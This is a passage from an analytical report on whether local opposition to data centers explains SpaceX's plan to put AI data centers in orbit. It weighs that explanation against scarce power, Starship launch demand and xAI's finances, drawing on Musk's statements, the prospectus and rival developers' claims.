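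President Trump has proposed a dividend, which could also make data centers more popular. Its effect would depend on who received it. A fund of $1 billion a year would pay $20,000 to each of 50,000 neighbors, but only about $3 to each American. Payments also can't satisfy everyone, because some opponents object mainly to the environmental harm. Officials who took money in return for a permit would invite accusations of bribery, so any deal needs to be a public, written agreement.

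**Self-supplied power.** A site with its own generators costs about $15–20 million per megawatt excluding chips, compared with $12–15 million for one on the grid, according to SemiAnalysis. The difference is at most $8 billion per gigawatt, less than a tenth of the extra cost of orbit. SemiAnalysis expects self-powered sites to provide half of new AI data center capacity by 2028, up from under 7% in 2025.

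This mainly avoids the wait for a grid connection, which can last about seven years in northern Virginia. It also addresses some complaints about electricity bills. But it can make opposition worse, as the turbines in Southaven did, and it doesn't help where a town has banned large data centers.

Moving to a friendlier state or an existing site is probably the best option for most companies. It works especially well for training, because the computers that train a model can be far from the people who use it. A company that starts again in another state might lose a year or two, about as long as Project Blue has lost since Tucson refused to annex its site.

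Converted cryptocurrency mines could be faster, because they already have power and often cooling. SemiAnalysis counts about 2 GW of contracted conversions by the end of 2026 and 5 GW by the end of 2027, at about the same cost as ordinary sites on the grid. But it expects companies to use most of the limited supply within a few years. If more states adopt moratoriums, the places that still welcome data centers will be able to demand more from developers.

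SpaceX itself doesn't seem to be running out of places to build on Earth. Musk expects it to add about 10 GW there in 2027. JPMorgan expects only about 9 GW in total by 2029 and thinks SpaceX will then turn to orbit for further growth.

**Other countries.** SemiAnalysis thinks data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, including sites it hasn't yet identified. Some governments welcome data centers and give local residents little power to stop them. But a company that builds abroad may need American export licenses for its chips, the foreign government could change its terms, and military customers may insist on computers in the United States. For most commercial work, these are smaller obstacles than building a radiator that lasts five years in orbit without repairs.

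Congress could stop towns from refusing data centers. Federal law already limits the reasons a town can give for rejecting a cell tower, and it lets companies with federal approval build interstate gas pipelines over local objections. A similar law for data centers might remove the local veto for very little money, but the new Democratic majorities are unlikely to pass one because so many of their members promised tighter rules.

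The administration can do more on land the federal government owns, where local zoning generally doesn't apply to federal projects. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for possible AI data centers. Private developers there would still need air permits and electricity, and neighbors could still sue.

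## Whether local opposition explains SpaceX's plan

Local opposition probably did not cause SpaceX's plan to put data centers in orbit. Musk committed the company to the idea a year before the November 2026 votes, and he and SpaceX have nearly always given a shortage of electricity as the main reason. But opposition could make the plan more attractive, or easier to sell. Many people who discussed Musk's remarks after the election treated these claims as one, although they need different evidence.

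| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Opposition caused the plan | A lost or threatened site before the plan began, or company records showing that executives chose orbit because of one |
| Opposition makes the plan more attractive | Refusals and delays on the ground that raise the value of computing in orbit |
| Opposition helps to sell the plan | SpaceX or its supporters using it to persuade investors, officials or the public |

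Local opposition to data centers on Earth could help SpaceX win support for its plan even if that opposition played no part in the company's decision.

### The reasons Musk and SpaceX gave

In late 2025, Musk argued for the plan by citing power and cost, not local opposition. He made the plan public on X on October 31, writing that larger versions of the Starlink satellites would work as data centers and that "SpaceX will be doing this." At an investment forum in Washington that November, he argued that orbit would become the cheapest place to run AI within about five years, because nobody could build power plants on Earth fast enough to add hundreds of gigawatts a year. In December he wrote that easy sources of electric power were already hard to find.

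Musk came closest to giving a local reason for the plan on February 2, 2026, in a memo announcing that SpaceX had acquired xAI. He wrote that data centers on the ground could not meet AI's demand for electricity, even in the near term, "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment," as quoted in Scientific American. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* includes more of the memo, including his conclusion that AI can only keep growing in space. Condon and O'Brien (2026) took their title, *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*, from that conclusion.

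The memo gives local harm as a supporting reason, but Musk was arguing that more data centers would hurt communities, not that communities would stop them. His main reason was still electricity, and Telecompetitor's *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Musk Eyes Space-Based Data Centers* also presents electricity as the main reason. Residents of Southaven might agree with Musk about the harm and wonder why his company kept adding turbines near their homes.

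A few days later, in the Cheeky Pint interview in which Musk complained about utilities and gas turbines, an interviewer asked about covering Nevada with solar panels, and Musk told him to try getting the permits. The interviewer suggested that space was really a way around regulation, and Musk replied that it was harder to scale on the ground than in space. The difficulty of getting permits is a fairly strong supporting reason for the plan. But a solar farm that size would need years of federal environmental review even if everyone nearby wanted it, because the federal government owns most of Nevada.

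SpaceX gave its fullest explanation in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under the heading "Why This Matters Now", it wrote that demand for computing was growing much faster than the supply of electricity. US generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. Elsewhere, SpaceX cites industry estimates that US data centers needed 62 gigawatts in 2025 but had only 49 available.

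In its prospectus, SpaceX cites local obstacles as a supporting reason for its plan. It expects constant sunlight to let it get around "power procurement, grid interconnections, and permitting" and put each new generation of chips to work sooner than its competitors. Permitting comes last in that list, and the passage doesn't mention residents.

SpaceX warns investors in its risk factors section that growing scrutiny of data centers' ecological footprint could lead to "community opposition," fines or orders to change its practices. The warning is about its data centers on the ground, and SpaceX did not propose putting data centers in orbit as the remedy.

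In another risk factor, SpaceX lists developments that would weaken the case for orbit. These include a breakthrough in energy on the ground, such as cheaper nuclear power, and slower growth in demand for AI, which existing data centers might then be able to meet. The list doesn't include a law overriding local vetoes or a change in public opinion, as one would expect if SpaceX had chosen orbit mainly to escape those vetoes. This isn't conclusive, since lawyers write risk factors to protect the company rather than to explain its thinking, but it fits what SpaceX has written elsewhere.

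In August 2026 Musk gave permits more weight, citing both permits and limited power when he predicted that AI would have to grow in orbit from 2029. iXBT's *SpaceX строит собственные электростанции* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports a warning from Musk about power alone. He expected AI companies to run short of electricity in 2027, and pointed to Google and Anthropic, which rent computing capacity from SpaceX. His solution for 2027 was for SpaceX to build its own power plants on the ground.

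Local opposition was never the main reason in these statements. Musk didn't mention it in 2025. In 2026, he and SpaceX added related problems as supporting reasons, first harm to communities and then permits. In his November talk with Baron, Musk likewise made a long argument about power and a short joke about pitchforks.

### Whether opposition caused the plan

The November votes cannot have caused SpaceX's plan, which the company had announced a year earlier and submitted to the FCC in January. The votes also had little to do with SpaceX's own sites, since none of the local measures was in Tennessee, Mississippi or Texas, where SpaceX has its known large data centers and plans to build most of its new ones.

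The broader claim that Musk turned to orbit because of the opposition xAI had already met in Memphis is harder to dismiss, because the timing fits. In a July 2026 letter to Musk, Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, wrote that xAI's data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi had drawn alarm "from the outset". He dated the first gas turbines to June 2024, more than a year before Musk's post about Starlink satellites. By October 2025, Tucson had also refused to annex Project Blue, and opponents elsewhere were blocking or delaying dozens of projects.

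But opposition had barely hindered xAI by then. The company had kept its first site running, won a permit for 15 turbines and started again across the state line. Losing a site would have given Musk a reason to look for somewhere without neighbors, but he had mostly learned that he could build quickly despite them. Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe SpaceX's continued expansion on the ground, which is hard to reconcile with a retreat from Earth.

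SpaceX might have been reluctant to cite local opposition as a motive, since few companies like to tell investors that they are unwelcome. But SpaceX disclosed the risk of opposition in its prospectus, and Musk joked about it on stage, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain why neither of them connected it to the plan.

Internal documents would be much better evidence than public statements. The lawsuits over the Southaven turbines might eventually make some public, although they concern pollution and noise rather than SpaceX's reasons for building satellites. For now, the broader claim is possible but has little direct support. Opposition may well have been one of many irritations that made Musk receptive to the idea.

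### Scarce power

The best-supported rival explanation is Musk's own, the difficulty of generating enough electricity on Earth, and it is strongest at very large scale. American power plants produce about 500 gigawatts on average, so growth of 3% a year adds about 15 gigawatts for all uses combined. SpaceX hopes to eventually launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. Powering that much on the ground in the United States would mean adding a fifth of the country's current electricity output every year, which would be extremely hard even if every town welcomed it.

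A shortage of power is a weaker explanation for the first satellites. SpaceX can still find several gigawatts of electricity on the ground, and its early launches will add very little by comparison. Those launches make sense mainly as practice for a time when power is much scarcer.

Residents can worsen the power shortage by blocking power lines and power plants, so someone could argue that local opposition is behind SpaceX's plan even if the stated reason is a lack of power. This argument has some merit, but the shortage also comes from turbine backlogs and slow grid studies, which have little to do with local opposition.

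Environmental critics doubt that putting data centers in orbit would help the environment as much as SpaceX suggests. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a public catalog of objects in orbit, told Scientific American that solar panels and satellite factories also have environmental costs. He also worries that even a small failure rate would leave "a very large number of space mines". Musk could sincerely want more electrical power even if McDowell is right, because McDowell's doubts are about how well the plan would work.

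### Demand for Starship launches

SpaceX also needs something for Starship to carry. It spent $3 billion developing the rocket in 2025 and $930 million more in the first three months of 2026. Starship will pay off only if it flies often, and the existing market is far too small for that. The world launched about 2,600 tons of payload in 2025, which 26 Starship flights could carry at 100 tons each.

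Data centers would solve that problem many times over. SpaceX estimates that launching 100 gigawatts of data centers a year would mean carrying about a million tons to orbit, roughly 450 times what the company launched in 2025. At 100 tons per flight, that is 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

SpaceX has created its own demand for launches before. It says in its prospectus that it developed Starlink after realizing that its launch capacity "would eventually outstrip demand from traditional space customers alone." Applying this reasoning to data centers is an inference, but a natural one, because SpaceX presents Starlink as the model for building new businesses on cheap launches.

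However, SpaceX warned in one of its risk factors that it might put its own payloads ahead of those of government and commercial customers to reach its goals for computing in orbit. A company worried about empty rockets would be unlikely to expect a shortage of launches. The likely explanation is that launches will be scarce while Starship is new but could become plentiful if it ever flies every day.

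### Money for xAI and support for the share price

The most skeptical explanation is that the plan for data centers in space gives a profitable rocket and satellite company a reason to own xAI, which needs a great deal of money. SpaceX's AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion that Starlink and its other connectivity services earned. The AI loss turned what would have been an operating profit of about $3.8 billion into a loss of $2.6 billion for the company as a whole. AI accounted for about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026.

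*xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warned at the time of the merger that acquiring xAI exposed SpaceX to the risk that the AI boom is a bubble. The article cited a reported profit margin of around 50% for SpaceX, but the later prospectus supports that figure only before depreciation and some other costs. SpaceX's operating margin without AI was about 24% in 2025, so it had less profit to spare for xAI than the article suggested.

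The timing also looks convenient. SpaceX applied to launch its million satellites three days before it announced the merger, which reportedly created a company worth $1.25 trillion. Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* questioned why the application had arrived alongside other company news. In its later share offering, SpaceX put its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, 93% of it from AI. Without AI, and the claim that SpaceX alone can run it cheaply in orbit, the company could have promised investors much less.

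Musk also has a large personal stake. He will receive about 302 million restricted shares if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and completes data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. The shares would be worth about $32 billion at the average price SpaceX paid to buy back ordinary shares in the spring of 2026. But 100 terawatts is a thousand times the 100 gigawatts a year that SpaceX gives as its long-term goal, so the award does little to explain why Musk wants satellites in 2027. The shares he already owns give him a better reason to keep investors excited.

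In December 2025 Eric Berger, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, argued that SpaceX had decided to go public largely to pay for data centers in space, and Musk replied that Berger was accurate. This reverses the cause and effect in the financial explanation, which holds that SpaceX promised data centers in order to sell shares. Both explanations could be true, and a founder has obvious reasons to prefer Berger's.

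SpaceX's warnings to investors don't necessarily mean that it doubts the plan, though they are sometimes taken that way. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), which described an early version of the filing in April, found it far more cautious than Musk's public statements. But US securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, so SpaceX would have had to warn investors about an untested technology even if every executive was sure it would work.

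The financial explanation accounts better for the timing and scale of the announcements than for the idea itself. Musk committed SpaceX to data centers in orbit three months before the merger. Since then the company has designed a satellite, worked with Nvidia on computers for it and won a license, which is more than it would need to do just to support a share price. Scarce power and the need to fill Starship probably led Musk to the plan, and xAI's costs and the share offering probably made him promote it harder and sooner.

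### What other developers say

Comparing SpaceX with its rivals in orbital computing can help test these explanations, because the rivals don't share all of SpaceX's circumstances. The Next Web names Starcloud, Google and Blue Origin among them.

Starcloud, a startup that has no launch business and has never had a data center in Memphis, made a similar case in a 2024 white paper. It argued mainly from cheap solar power and cooling, but it also promised that data centers in orbit could grow without the permitting constraints that developers face on Earth. Permitting was a supporting reason, as it is for SpaceX, and Starcloud gave it before local bans surged in 2025. SpaceX's prospectus lists an article by Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, among its sources.

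Google presents Project Suncatcher as a way to use the Sun's energy at a much larger scale. When it announced the project, Google also said that computing in space would reduce the effect on Earth's resources. This is close to the environmental part of Musk's memo, but Google did not cite local opposition.

Blue Origin comes closest to citing local concerns. In October 2025, its founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted large data centers in space, emphasizing the constant sunlight and absence of weather there. In its FCC application the following spring, the company wrote that its satellites would ease the pressure on American communities by moving energy- and water-intensive computing off the ground. Like Musk in February, it described burdens on communities rather than their power to refuse data centers. The argument also suited the FCC, which has to decide whether an application serves the public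 interest.

All three companies put energy first, which strengthens the case that power is a motive for SpaceX too. Google and Starcloud, a startup with no connection to xAI, have reached much the same idea, which would be odd if SpaceX's plan were only a way to rescue xAI. Launch demand could be a motive for SpaceX and Blue Origin, which both build rockets, but not for Starcloud, which buys its launches.

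### Whether opposition makes orbit more attractive

Local opposition makes orbit more attractive, but so far only slightly. Every ban or delay raises the value of computing that needs no local permit, and the backlash had spread widely even before the election. In *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics*, Neuman (2026) reported for NPR in September that data centers were dividing communities across the country and creating unlikely alliances. If the backlash continues into the 2030s, it could determine whether some satellites are worth building, though at 2026 costs it almost never would.

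SpaceX has also continued to look for land since the vote. Davis (2026), in *Southern Arizona residents blast SpaceX data center proposal*, reported on November 19 that people at a public meeting in Sierra Vista had objected to a SpaceX data center over its energy and water use, noise, air quality and disruption to wildlife. What happens to the project could be better evidence of the company's motives than anything Musk has said. If SpaceX lost the site, moving the planned computing to orbit would be evidence that opposition was driving its decisions, while choosing another county, as most developers would do, would be evidence against that.

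Texas could provide a larger test. Vaughan's *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk's Texas Data Center Ambitions*, in The Information's newsletter on AI infrastructure, notes that Musk moved early in Tennessee and Mississippi but came to Texas after OpenAI and others, whose projects there are further along. A pause on new approvals might therefore hurt SpaceX more than its rivals. But the Democrats' victories may not stop him, as the title suggests.

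### How the joke became an argument about zoning

The claim that local opposition helps to sell the plan has the most support, although commentators have made that argument more than SpaceX has. In June, five months before the vote, Tokos (2026) wrote in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, published by the Brookings Institution, that tech leaders were pitching data centers in orbit as a solution to both limits on the power grid and "community backlash". SpaceX has listed freedom from zoning permits as an advantage of Starmind, and Musk cited the hardship of communities in his memo to justify a merger.

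After the election, writers gave local opposition a much larger role. Within days, Tiarsmith, who called Musk's post "cryptic", and Rogers both tied his remarks to the backlash. By the end of the month, *Houston, We Have a Zoning Solution* (Eastman, 2026), a commentary on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, had made that link its main argument. It presented Musk as moving America's AI construction off the planet while voters restricted it on the ground. The piece appeared within days of the FCC's approval, so the license looked like a response to the votes, but SpaceX had applied for it nine months before they took place.

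Eastman also blamed the votes on a campaign tied to groups linked to China. But such a campaign can't explain opposition as broad as the polls had found by the spring.

The zoning argument appeals to people who already think local governments have too much power to stop construction. It also makes an expensive, unproven project look like a practical response to a problem in the news. But SpaceX has a reason not to press the argument too hard, since investors who become convinced that neighbors can stop data centers may worry more about the ones it is building on the ground now.
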